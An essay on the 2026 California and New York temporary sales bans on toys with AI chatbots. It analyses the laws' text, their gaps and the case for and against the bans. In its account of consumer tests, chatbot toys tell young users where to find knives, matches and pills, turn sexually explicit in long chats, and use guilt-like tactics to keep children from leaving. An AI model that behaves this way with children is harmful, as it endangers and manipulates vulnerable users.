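# Temporary sales bans on categories of AI products

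## What a sales moratorium is, and the 2026 laws on AI toys

A sales moratorium is a law that forbids anyone to sell one kind of product for a limited time. It applies to the whole category, so even companies whose products have never hurt anybody have to stop selling them. Legislators tend to use one when a product is new, they suspect it does harm, and they want time to study it or write rules for it. In 2026 California and New York adopted sales moratoriums on toys that contain AI chatbots. California's lasts until 1 January 2031, and New York's lasts five years from February 2027. A bill on the same toys also reached Congress, and one in Maryland died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

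News reports use the word "ban" for several quite different measures. Suppose that a talking bear tells a four-year-old where to look for matches. (Testers got answers of this kind from real toys, which is part of why both states acted.) Here is what would happen to the bear under the measures that people most often confuse with a sales moratorium:

- In a recall, the maker takes back that model of bear, usually after someone has shown that it has a defect. Every other talking bear stays in the shops.
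- Under a permanent ban, no shop may sell talking bears until a legislature votes to let them back. Under a moratorium the bears come back on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them out. The two laws could match word for word except in the last line, and that line decides which side has to win a vote later.
- Under premarket approval, which the United States uses for new drugs, each product must pass a review before anyone may sell it. A maker with good evidence has a way in. Under a moratorium it has none, however good its bear is.
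- A general pause is a halt to developing or training advanced AI as such. The company that trained the model behind the bear would have to stop training the next one, and the bear itself could stay on sale.

Confusingly, "AI moratorium" is also a common name for proposals to stop US states from regulating AI, which would threaten laws like these two.

### What is inside the toy

Talking toys existed long before the AI now inside them. *SB 867* (2026), an analysis by the staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, describes Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel released in 2015. A child pressed the doll's belt buckle and spoke. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software chose the best reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, and the doll spoke it. The doll could also store details from one conversation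 and bring them up weeks later. Privacy complaints eventually drove it off the market.

A chatbot toy has the same microphone and internet link as Hello Barbie, but its server runs a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a conversation. The model composes a new reply to whatever the child has said, and the toy speaks it aloud without anyone having checked it. This makes the toy far more entertaining, but the maker cannot read through everything it might say before selling it.

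The model in an AI toy often belongs to a company other than the toymaker. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its rivals are general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2025 report in which the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, examined four chatbot toys on the market and found that three relied on some version of ChatGPT. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but makers market many of these toys for children as young as three.

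This division of labour matters for any law on the toys. The toymaker chooses the stuffing, the voice and perhaps some instructions and filters, while the model company decides what the model learns and when to replace it. Because the model runs on a server, a toy's answers can change without any change to the toy itself. A child can also talk to the same model through an app on a parent's phone.

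A ban on a product therefore differs from a limit on a capability, which is something an AI model can do in any product. New York has now tried a version of each. On 28 October 2026, four weeks before the toy law, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate act on chatbots and minors. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), companies may not offer users under 18 a chatbot that pretends to be human, builds emotional dependency, encourages self-harm or engages in sexually explicit conversation. The penalty can reach $25,000, and the act sets up a public website for complaints. The act limits only what companies may offer to minors, and the models keep their abilities. But because it applies to the chatbot's behaviour, a company cannot avoid it by moving the chatbot from a toy bear to a phone.

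The toy law instead applies according to the product a chatbot is sold in, however the chatbot behaves. It bans the sale of a toy bear containing a perfectly behaved chatbot, but does not cover a badly behaved chatbot on a tablet. This makes violations easier to identify, because an inspector can see whether a shop is selling a talking bear, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether a chatbot "builds emotional dependency". The drawback is that what the law forbids only loosely matches what worries people.

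### California's SB 867

California already had a law on companion chatbots when its legislators took up AI toys. SB 243, which Senator Steve Padilla wrote in 2025, requires companies that run such chatbots to tell users they are not talking to a person if they might otherwise believe they are, keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. Padilla's SB 867 adds a section on toys to the same chapter of the state's Business and Professions Code. The advocacy group Children Now sponsored the bill, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it. The Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed it. The Senate passed it 39–0, the Assembly amended it, and the Senate accepted the amendments on 31 August, again by 39–0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed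 it on 10 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) gives the enacted text of the new section, which is two sentences long. The first sentence bars anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with the intention of selling or exchanging it, or displaying or offering one to a retailer. The drafters seem to have borrowed this list from an older California law on toys contaminated with toxic substances, which has the same verbs in nearly the same order. Selling a toxic toy is a misdemeanor, a lesser crime, but selling a chatbot toy exposes the seller only to a civil lawsuit.

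The ban does not cover buying, owning or playing with a chatbot toy, or running the online service that produces replies for toys already in people's homes. A toy bear given to a child at Christmas in 2026 can lawfully keep talking for the whole length of the ban if its maker keeps the servers on.

Two definitions decide which products the ban reaches. A toy is a physical product that a company has "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. The word "physical" leaves out apps and websites. The three verbs are alternatives, so a company that designs a robot for adults and then advertises it to ten-year-olds has made a toy. (The age limit stood at 18 in earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) sets out alongside the final one.)

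The definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243, and a product must meet every part of it. The product must be an AI system that people use in ordinary language, and its replies must be human-like and adapt to what the user says. It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes showing human-like traits and being able to keep up a relationship over multiple conversations. Because the product only has to be capable of this, advertising a toy bear as a spelling tutor does not exempt it if it can also act as a friend.

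The definition then leaves out three kinds of bot:

- bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical help;
- characters in video games that can talk only about the game, and that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
- stand-alone voice assistants, the familiar smart speaker, provided that they do not sustain a relationship and are not likely to draw an emotional response from the user.

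The smart speaker is the exclusion to watch, since a smart speaker and a talking toy can have nearly the same parts.

The two sentences do not include a remedy, but SB 867 is part of the companion chatbot chapter, so that chapter's enforcement section applies. A person who has suffered "injury in fact", meaning a real and concrete harm, can sue the violator. The court can order the violator to stop and award the plaintiff legal fees, costs, and damages equal to the greater of the actual loss and $1,000 per violation. The section does not assign any state agency to look for violations.

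The second sentence is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date regardless of what has been learned by then. It repeals the ban on 1 January 2031. The text gives no starting date, so California's default rule applies and the ban begins on 1 January 2027. The ban therefore lasts four years, which matches the committee staff's description.

### New York's S.9408A

New York's law came from Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from southern Brooklyn who had helped to pass the RAISE Act, another of the state's AI laws. He was drafting it in March, according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids' toys* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Kassay sponsored the Assembly's version. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *A 11144* (2026) records that the Assembly replaced its own bill with the Senate's S.9408A on 2 June. The Assembly later passed that text.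 Hochul signed it on 24 November 2026 at Grandma's Place, a book and toy shop in Harlem, according to King's *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026).

The signed text is the amended print of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which adds a new Article 48 with three sections to that law. The first section defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with an "AI companion" embedded in it or integrated with it. The definition of "AI companion" comes from section 1700 of the same law, and that of "children's toy" from a federal statute on consumer products. In practice, the federal definition covers toys for children of 12 and under, the age that Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. A talking robot for 14-year-olds can therefore be sold legally in New York but not in California. If New York's legislature amends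 section 1700 to deal with chatbots on phones, it will also change the toy ban, perhaps without meaning to. A change to the federal definition could also alter the ban, because the New York text adopts "any successor provision" along with that definition.

Under the second section's ban, no person or company, and no agent, employee, affiliate or owner of a company, may manufacture, exchange, hold for sale, distribute or sell a chatbot toy in the state. "Hold for sale" covers stock in a warehouse, so a retailer with unsold toys has to ship them out of New York before the ban begins. California's list has no equivalent of "distribute," which is broad enough to cover giving toys away. As in California, families may keep chatbot toys they already own, and the ban doesn't cover running the service behind them.

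The third section gives enforcement to the attorney general. She can ask a court to stop a violation that has happened or is about to happen, and she can seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation. She does not have to prove that the toy injured anyone. This is nearly the reverse of California's scheme, in which an injured person brings the case and the state has no assigned role. The ban applies to everybody, but the enforcement section refers only to an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. Hughes reported that the law covers online and physical retailers, but it is unclear from the text whether a shop that only sells the toy "provides" the companion inside it.

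The act takes effect on 22 February 2027, the ninetieth day after it became law. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, points out that this leaves the 2026 holiday season unaffected. The act expires five years later, in February 2032. New York's ban will therefore outlast California's by nearly fourteen months, unless one of the legislatures changes its law first.

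### The study that dropped out of the New York bill

Supporters have described New York's law as a pause during which the state will study the toys, and the bill did begin that way. Its first print, dated 10 March in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contained a section headed "Interagency study". That section required the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of the state's office for digital innovation and governance to produce a joint report within four years of the ban's start. The report was to go to the governor and the legislature's leaders and be published online.

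The section listed fifteen subjects. Four concerned the child: the toys' educational value, emotional attachment and dependency, the replacement of human company, and how all this varies with the child's stage of development. Three concerned parents, including whether parental controls work and whether parents use them. Two concerned how the toys respond to unsuitable topics and to signs that a child is in danger. Four covered data and security, one covered the business model, such as subscriptions and virtual currencies that a toy might promote to its user, and the last was a catch-all.

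The research agenda was decent, though long for four offices that the bill gave no extra money. The timing was also sensible, because a report at the end of year four would have given legislators a year to act on it before the ban expired. But the bill did not tie the expiry date to the report, so the ban would have ended on the same day whatever the report found, even if it was late.

The amended print, which Hochul signed, omits the section on the study and the definitions that only the study needed, such as "data analytics". The Assembly's bill changed in the same way. The study was already gone from its second print, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), while a routine clause on what happens if a court strikes down part of the law remained until the third.

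Some later accounts of the bill missed the change. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a press release Gounardes put out on 2 June, cites the amended bill by number but describes the first print, in which an interagency task force would study the risks while the ban lasts. MultiState's weekly update, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, repeats the point about the task force. At the signing in November, Gounardes still spoke of giving New York time to study how the toys affect children, although the signed text does not require a study.

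We can only guess why the study was dropped, but one plausible reason is that Hochul has a record of rejecting bills that order studies. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) mentions a 2024 bill on electric-car charging stations that she vetoed as one of a batch of "study bills". A sponsor might well have cut the study to make her more likely to sign the ban.

Legislators could still restore the study. New York's governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will later pass an agreed rewrite, known as a chapter amendment. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Hochul regularly uses these amendments to win concessions without a veto. Neither Hughes nor the FingerLakes1.com staff mentions such an agreement for the toy law. Finding out what the law requires in 2028, for example, would mean checking the governor's approval memorandum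 and any amendments from the 2027 session as well as the text she signed.

### What neither law contains

Both laws end on a fixed date, and neither has an exit criterion, a condition written in advance that ends or changes the ban when it is met. Sales would stay illegal even if several good studies in 2028 found that the toys do children no harm, or if a company built a bear that passed every test. If researchers found in late 2030 that the toys seriously damage young children's speech, California's ban would still lapse on 1 January 2031. In either case the legislature could pass a new law. According to Gounardes's release, lawmakers can extend the ban when it expires, or allow the toys with or without regulation. If they don't act, the toys can be sold again under whatever other rules exist by then.

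Legislators would find it hard to write an exit criterion without first deciding what the ban is for, and the two sponsors give somewhat different answers. Gounardes wants experts to study the effect on children and then design protections. Padilla, in the statement that the Assembly committee's staff printed, wants time to "modernize guardrails" so that safety rules can catch up with the technology. A ban meant to allow time for research could end when the research is done, whereas one meant to allow time for new rules could end when they take effect, even if nobody has learned anything new about children. Neither legislature specified which purpose it had in mind or assigned anyone the work. SB 867's official digest records no appropriation and no need for fiscal committee review, as one would expect of a law that gives state offices no duties.

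Both laws also lack an evidence standard, meaning a rule on what kind and amount of proof is needed to impose, keep or lift a ban, and who must supply it. Neither contains legislative findings, the paragraphs that sometimes open a law and state the facts that led the legislature to act. The reasons for the bans are in press releases and committee papers, which are not binding. A legislator deciding in 2030 whether California should renew its ban will find no statement of how much harm justified it. Neither law specifies whether makers must show at that point that their toys are safe or the state must show that they are dangerous. New York's only sentence about proof, which spares the attorney general from showing an injury, applies to lawsuits against violators and not to whether the ban should continue.

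Neither law has a research exemption, which would let people make and use a banned product in approved studies. In both states the ban on manufacture has no exceptions. On a plain reading, a university laboratory in California that builds its own chatbot bear, with better safeguards, to test on children has manufactured a banned toy. In New York even a study with ready-made toys looks risky, because a researcher who hands them out to fifty families has arguably distributed them. It seems unlikely that a prosecutor or a parent would go after a developmental psychologist, but university lawyers and ethics boards are cautious, and even an unlikely lawsuit may be enough to stop a project.

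New York's toy law has no exemption for research or education, or for projects already under way, though legislators included such exemptions in other bills they passed in the same session. Their ban on farming octopuses for food does not apply to octopuses raised for research or education, according to O'Donnell Solutions. Their one-year moratorium on large data centres exempts projects already under construction.

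These gaps look more or less serious depending on what one thinks of the bans to begin with. Some people think that a temporary ban on one kind of product is the right response to a new risk to children. Others would let the toys stay on sale under safety rules and testing. California has taken a step in that direction too, since in the same month as SB 867 Newsom signed a law that, according to Xinhua, requires chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and to submit to independent audits. Still others think that a temporary ban on toys does too little, and they want either a permanent ban or a pause that reaches well beyond toys. Much of the disagreement between the three camps comes down to five questions:

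- Does stopping sales help anyone learn about harm? Some harms come to light only because people use a product (learning from use), and a ban cuts that off. Others come to light through research that goes on whether or not the product is on sale (learning by waiting), and a ban gives that research time.
- How did earlier temporary bans end, and did evidence have much to do with it?
- What evidence should a legislature need before it imposes a ban, and before it lifts one?
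- Can a law cover the right products, when a bear, a smart speaker and a phone can all run the same model?
- Can a state enforce the ban, and will the ban survive in court?

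## The case for a temporary ban on one kind of product

Supporters of the toy bans mostly argue that nobody knows whether AI toys damage children's development, that the damage could be serious, and that companies shouldn't find out by selling the toys to three-year-olds. When Senator Steve Padilla announced SB 867, he said that children "cannot be used as lab rats for Big Tech to experiment on", according to a release from his office. The Assembly passed the bill 74–1, according to a later release from his office, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*.

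### The argument

The argument starts with who uses the toys. Children under five cannot yet tell an AI from a human, according to Gounardes's June release on the New York State Senate site. The fact sheet for SB 867 adds that children cannot meaningfully consent to the use of their data. Children Now, in a letter that the Assembly committee's staff quoted at length, cited research suggesting that young children credit conversational AI with human-like knowledge and authority, and so may follow bad advice from it. (The studies of children that it cited date from 2017 and 2019, so they involved much simpler assistants than today's.)

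Young children can't consent to most things, so parents decide for them. The argument therefore also needs parents to be poor judges of these toys, and there is decent evidence that they are. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) is a report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group whose toy tests Padilla cited when he announced his bill. The group's researchers used a robot called the Miko 3 for over an hour in one week, but its app for parents showed 19 minutes. They also paid for a subscription that advertised screen-time limits, but the limits applied only to part of the phone app and not to the robot. Even a careful parent would have been misinformed. An update to the model can also make a toy behave differently in March than it did when a parent checked it in December.

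Supporters worry most about harm that would develop slowly. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics argued in its letter to the committee that children develop social and emotional skills through trusted adults, other children and imaginative play, whereas companion chatbots simulate attachment. In Senate testimony quoted by Murray and colleagues, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein said that bots that interfere with a young child's bond with a caregiver would have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". Emergency rooms would not record this kind of harm, which might appear years later as poorer speech or fewer friends, too late for the child to get those years back.

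The evidence for this step is thin, and much of it concerns older children. The paediatricians' letter relies heavily on research about adolescents, including a survey in which 33% of young people used AI companions for social interaction. Padilla's main example is Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot. These are good reasons to worry about teenagers using chatbots, but they offer little evidence about how talking toys affect four-year-olds.

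Supporters also point to a gap in the law. Murray and colleagues report that toys sold in the United States must meet more than 100 tests and safety standards, including limits on lead, small parts, magnets and cords. A toy held to the ear may not be louder than 65 decibels, but none of the standards they describe covers what a toy says. California's SB 243 covers chatbots. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the law requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A toy bear that described sexual practices in words, or explained where to find knives, might well still comply.

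This gap has narrowed since Padilla announced his bill. New York's October act on chatbots and minors covers sexually explicit conversation. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reported on 3 December that Amazon was removing toys and introducing strict controls on new ones. Amazon can drop this policy whenever it likes, so it does not replace a public standard, but the description of the toys as "virtually unregulated" in Gounardes's June release is now harder to defend.

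A large part of Gounardes's argument is that technology companies put profits before children's safety and families suffer as a result. This has some force because many of these toys earn money after the sale. Miko charges $14.99 a month for extra content, and its robot sometimes suggested that content to users who had no subscription. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media for families, found that some companies promote their toys as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. A company with this model gains from a child's attachment straight away, while any harm from that attachment comes later and falls on someone else. Waiting also makes a ban harder to pass. Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, and a legislature would presumably find it easier to delay a ChatGPT Barbie than to remove it from sale once it was popular.

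Finally, supporters expect children to lose little from the ban, since they can still have toys without chatbots. The paediatricians stressed that SB 867 leaves educational technology and ordinary interactive toys alone. This slightly overstates the exemption, because the bill also bans educational toys that can act as a friend. Children may lose some educational benefit, as Murray and colleagues mention a study in which a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. But they also note that researchers want specialised systems for this, unlike the general-purpose chatbots in today's toys.

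PIRG came to support a ban gradually. In December 2025, The National (2025) reported that the group saw considerable room to make the toys safer. Other advocates were already blunter, and Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025) advised families not to buy any. PIRG's California counterpart then backed SB 867. When New York's law was signed, PIRG's R.J. Cross welcomed it as a pause rather than a permanent ban. Cross said in Giella's *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (2026) that there could be room for toys that are really educational.

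### What US PIRG found

PIRG's researchers bought four toys for the 2025 report but could not test one, a small plastic robot, because it could not stay connected to the internet long enough. They asked the other three where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also raised sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. If a toy had an age setting, they reported results with it set to 5.

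| | Curio's Grok (rocket) | Miko 3 (robot) | FoloToy's Kumma (bear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised ages | 3–12 | 5–10 | None given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Mature topics, short chats | Usually changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
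| Mature topics, long chats | Kept its limits | Remembered too little for a long chat | Became sexually explicit |

One toy in three failed by a lenient standard, and all of them failed by a strict one. Kumma, a toy bear, was clearly the worst. After a researcher introduced a single sexual term, the bear explained it, asked about the user's preferences, and brought up new sexual topics.

The long conversations matter because a language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, including any unsuitable content. OpenAI, whose model Kumma ran on by default, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. The Miko 3 avoided the problem mostly because it usually treated each question as the start of a new conversation. This is awkward for toymakers, because a toy needs to remember a child and keep a conversation going to be a companion.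 But Grok kept its limits in long chats, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

The researchers also tried to leave. Kumma let them go, while Grok sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. The Miko 3 once made a frightened face and shook its body, and when a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, it started a music video.

In November 2026 PIRG published a second round of tests, covering seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects, and that their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Giella reports that a third toy, the Ily Yeti, also produced dangerous and mature content. Two or three of the seven toys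 therefore produced unsafe content, depending on the source, and that count excludes privacy problems such as a robotic pet that photographed a researcher while its "Minor Mode" was on.

Alilo promised a rigorous review after PIRG's tests in 2025, but its bunny failed again. Kumma, which FoloToy had briefly withdrawn, now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. So makers can fix these faults, but some don't. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that the new report flagged.

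### What adult testers can find out

A test like PIRG's is a good way to show that something can happen. If a toy bear explains bondage once, its maker's filters allow it, and harmless conversations elsewhere don't disprove that. The test is also good evidence against a maker's promise that the toy never discusses adult themes.

PIRG's testing can't show how often children get such answers. The researchers were adults trying to find faults, and they admitted that a child was unlikely to ask about sex in the way they did. They also noted that the toys' answers to the same question varied, so the published answers were only a sample. An example from Gounardes's release is in some ways more worrying, because a five-year-old could easily ask the same question. A tester told a Miko robot about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from, and the robot's suggestions included a roof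 and a window.

Seven toys are also too few to show much about the market. Even if PIRG had drawn them at random, three failures out of seven would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 10% to 80%. A pass is also weak evidence that a toy is safe. If a toy gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a thousand, a tester who has 30 conversations with it will find nothing 97% of the time. But if 100,000 children each talk to it once a day, they will get about 100 dangerous answers a day. For this reason, the SB 867 fact sheet is basically right to warn that a single flaw could affect millions of children.

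Other tests have different weaknesses. Common Sense Media found that 27% of the outputs in its tests were not appropriate for children, but those were answers to its testers' questions, so the figure does not measure the rate in ordinary play. Toymakers have run trials with families. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) quotes Curio on a two-year trial with about 2,000 families, and reports that Bondu, another toymaker, received no reports of unsafe behaviour in 18 months of trials with thousands of families. Those trials are much larger, but Bondu's result depends on parents noticing bad answers and reporting them.

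None of this work measures harm to children's development, which is the main reason supporters give for stopping sales of every chatbot toy. A toy bear with a perfect score on PIRG's test could still be bad for a child who talks to it for two hours a day. The tests are good evidence against particular toys and for better filters, but there is much less evidence of the slower, developmental harm.

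### The human-rights version

The United Nations' human rights office had made a similar argument about AI in general. In a September 2021 report on privacy and AI, Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments to halt the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards are in place. She called for an outright ban on systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law.

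A month earlier, independent UN experts had called for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and transfer of surveillance technology. Journalists had just reported that governments were using Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against reporters, activists and politicians. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had made much the same request in 2019.

This version rests on people's rights rather than on weighing harms against benefits. If a product threatens those rights, its seller can't make up for that by pleasing other customers, and anyone who wants to sell or use it should have to show that safeguards exist. This argument also leads to a different kind of ban. The UN calls were for a moratorium that would last until a condition was met, however long that took, whereas the bans in the toy laws end on a set date regardless.

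Neither call produced a global moratorium. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 permanently banned a short list of uses and set rules for selling other high-risk systems. A nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 urged states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it did not suspend sales. Costa Rica endorsed a moratorium on spyware in 2022. The United States put NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021 and restricted its own agencies' use of commercial spyware in 2023. Britain and France led a process that produced a voluntary code on spyware for governments in 2025.

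One likely reason for the difference is that "AI that poses a high risk to human rights" isn't a product that an inspector can find on a shelf. Another is that governments buy spyware, so they were being asked to give up something they wanted. They have no such interest in toy bears. The contrast suggests that narrow bans pass because they are narrow, but it is little evidence of whether they are wise.

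### From missing evidence to a ban

Uncertainty about a product's safety can't justify a ban by itself, because almost every new product has that uncertainty. Supporters of a ban need several more premises to reach their conclusion.

- The suspected harm has to be serious and reasonably plausible. Supporters have a specific mechanism in mind, the displacement of human company at an age when children learn from it, and that puts them well ahead of a vague fear of new technology.
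- Wrongly allowing sales has to be worse than wrongly stopping them. Suppose that a year of sales would do 20 times as much damage if the toys are harmful as it would do good if they are harmless. Then stopping sales for that year is the better bet if the chance of harm is above about 5%. Nobody knows whether 20 is the right number, but the arithmetic shows why supporters don't need to prove that harm is likely, and why they do need the ban to be cheap.
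- The ban has to reduce children's exposure. This is most plausible for very young children, for whom a toy may be the first way to reach a chatbot. It is much less plausible for a 15-year-old with a phone, so the argument fits New York's limit of 12 better than California's law, which covers toys for anyone under 16.
- Something has to change while sales are stopped. If nobody does the research or writes the rules, the same ignorance will justify another ban in 2031, and then another.

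The two laws are weakest on the last premise. Gounardes's June release described an interagency task force that would study the toys during New York's ban, but the text Hochul signed does not require that study, and California's law does not require one either. Cross told Daily Voice that if AI companions for young children stay legal, we won't know all the long-term effects until the first generation raised with them grows up. That is a good reason not to run the experiment on everybody. But if no children grow up with the toys, nobody will learn those effects either, so supporters will at some point have to accept shorter and smaller studies as good enough.

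More than 155 child safety groups and experts came closer to defining that point in a November 2026 letter, which asked Amazon and eBay to keep chatbot toys off sale until independent testing shows that they are safe. This gives makers a goal, but it leaves open which tests would count, and testing a toy's answers could not settle the worry about children's development. It also raises the question of whether a ban is needed, since a rule could require the test and let toys that pass stay on sale.

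## The case for safety rules and testing without a ban

Most opponents of the toy bans accept that some AI toys are unsafe. They would let companies keep selling AI toys under rules about what a toy may say, what it may record and who must test it. The essay *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026), published two weeks before Newsom signed SB 867, makes the fullest case for this view. Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, admits that his field has very little data on AI toys. He expects it to have about as little in 2031 if California stops sales until then.

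The toy industry opposes the bans too. After Hochul signed New York's law, the Toy Association, a trade group, said it opposes moratoriums, supports a "study approach" and is developing its own safety guidelines for AI toys, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). This position is roughly what one would expect from the industry, since the group's members could keep selling during the study and the group can't fine anyone for ignoring its guidelines. Two University of Cambridge researchers provide better support for opponents of the bans. They watched young children play with one of these toys and then called for standards.

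### What the Cambridge researchers saw

Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre published their report on 13 March 2026, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge centre that Gibson helps to direct. Their report was the first systematic study of how toys with generative AI might affect children up to age five.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a year-long project. The researchers surveyed people who work in early-years education, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, which also makes the Grok rocket that PIRG tested. None of the children had encountered such a toy before. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed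 each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation.

The toy Gabbo was bad at playing with children. It talked over them, mistook their parents' voices for theirs, and struggled when more than one person joined in. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Another three-year-old said "I'm sad", but the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot, and asked what to talk about next. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it responded with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

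That last reply sounds like a safeguard misfiring. It would also have passed a test like PIRG's, because it doesn't mention sex, knives or matches. A standard that covered only forbidden topics would miss most of what went wrong in London.

Goodacre worries that children will take their feelings to the toy instead of to an adult, and that the toy will fail to comfort them. The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, though Goodacre cautioned that this might only reflect their vivid imaginations. Many parents and educators were still hopeful about the toys. Most thought the toys could help children communicate, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it."

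The researchers recommended several things:

- Regulators should limit how far a toy may encourage a child to befriend it or confide in it.
- Toys should carry labels, including a safety kitemark (a British quality mark), so that families can judge which are suitable.
- Makers should test toys with children and consult child-protection specialists before release, and should publish clearer privacy policies.
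- AI companies should control more tightly which outside firms can use their models.
- Parents should play alongside the child and keep the toy in a shared room.

Fourteen first meetings with one toy can show what goes wrong, but not how often, or whether owning the toy for a year makes a child talk or play less well. The recommendations therefore rest partly on the researchers' judgement, as does the case for a ban. Hinduja is right that the researchers did not ask for a ban. But George Looker, who runs Babyzone, the charity that helped with the filming, said that companies should market these toys to parents only where "a robust evidence base exists" and clear safeguards are in place. If he meant that literally, no toy now on sale would qualify, and standards that strict would temporarily stop sales just as a ban would.

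### Careful makers and careless ones

Hinduja compares two hypothetical toys. One gives parents a transcript of every conversation, deletes it after 90 days and has working parental controls, while the other has none of these features. Because SB 867 bans both, he concludes that it removes a company's reason to spend money on safety.

This is a good argument, but it is weaker than he suggests, because the toys remain legal in most of the country. Suppose that better safeguards cost a maker $2 million and bring in $3 million of extra profit from parents across the United States. California and New York have about a sixth of the population, so losing them would cut the extra profit to about $2.5 million, and the safeguards would still be worth buying. If states with half the population banned the toys, the extra profit would drop to $1.5 million, and they would not. The argument therefore has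 limited force against bans in two states and much more against a national ban.

It also assumes that parents can tell the two toys apart, which they mostly can't at the moment. According to Daily Voice, the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November found many listings that promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. A maker that spends heavily on filters competes on price with sellers like these. Labels and compulsory tests would help, so the argument counts against leaving the market alone as well as against banning the toys.

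Supporters of the bans reply that if the danger is that a toy displaces friends and parents, careful makers may not be selling a safer product. A bear with excellent filters and a good memory could be a more absorbing companion. Hinduja answers that children have always loved stuffed animals and that developmental researchers regard this as healthy. He says the new element is the bear's replies, which standards can govern. He thinks attachment is a bigger problem with the romantic chatbots that teenagers use privately on their phones.

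I̶t̶ may be true that phones are worse without it being true that talking bears are fine.

An early-years worker in the Cambridge focus groups said AI toys differ from ordinary ones because they are toys that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". An ordinary teddy bear doesn't tell a child that it loves her. Standards could address part of this problem. Under the Cambridge proposal, a toy could answer questions and tell stories but could not call itself the child's best friend. If a maker followed that rule strictly enough, its toys might even fall outside California's ban, which covers only toys that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship.

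### Studying toys that are on sale

Supporters say that a ban gives researchers time to study the toys. Hinduja replies that it would prevent the most useful research, which is on how a year of ordinary use affects a developing child. An afternoon in a laboratory shows only how a child reacts to a toy that day, so he thinks researchers have to study the toys while they are in people's homes.

He is probably right about which question matters, but it is less clear that open sales help answer it. Companies sold AI toys freely throughout 2025, yet the first systematic study of children under five covered only 14 children and one toy. Whether or not the toys are on sale, somebody has to recruit families, pay for the research and follow the children for long enough.

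Researchers also don't need a mass market to study the toys. They could give them to a few hundred volunteer families and compare those families with others who got something else. But neither law exempts research, so Hinduja's objection is strong against both. It would be weaker against a ban that allowed approved studies.

### The repair of Kumma

Hinduja's main evidence that a ban is unnecessary is the story of Kumma, the toy bear that did worst in PIRG's 2025 tests.

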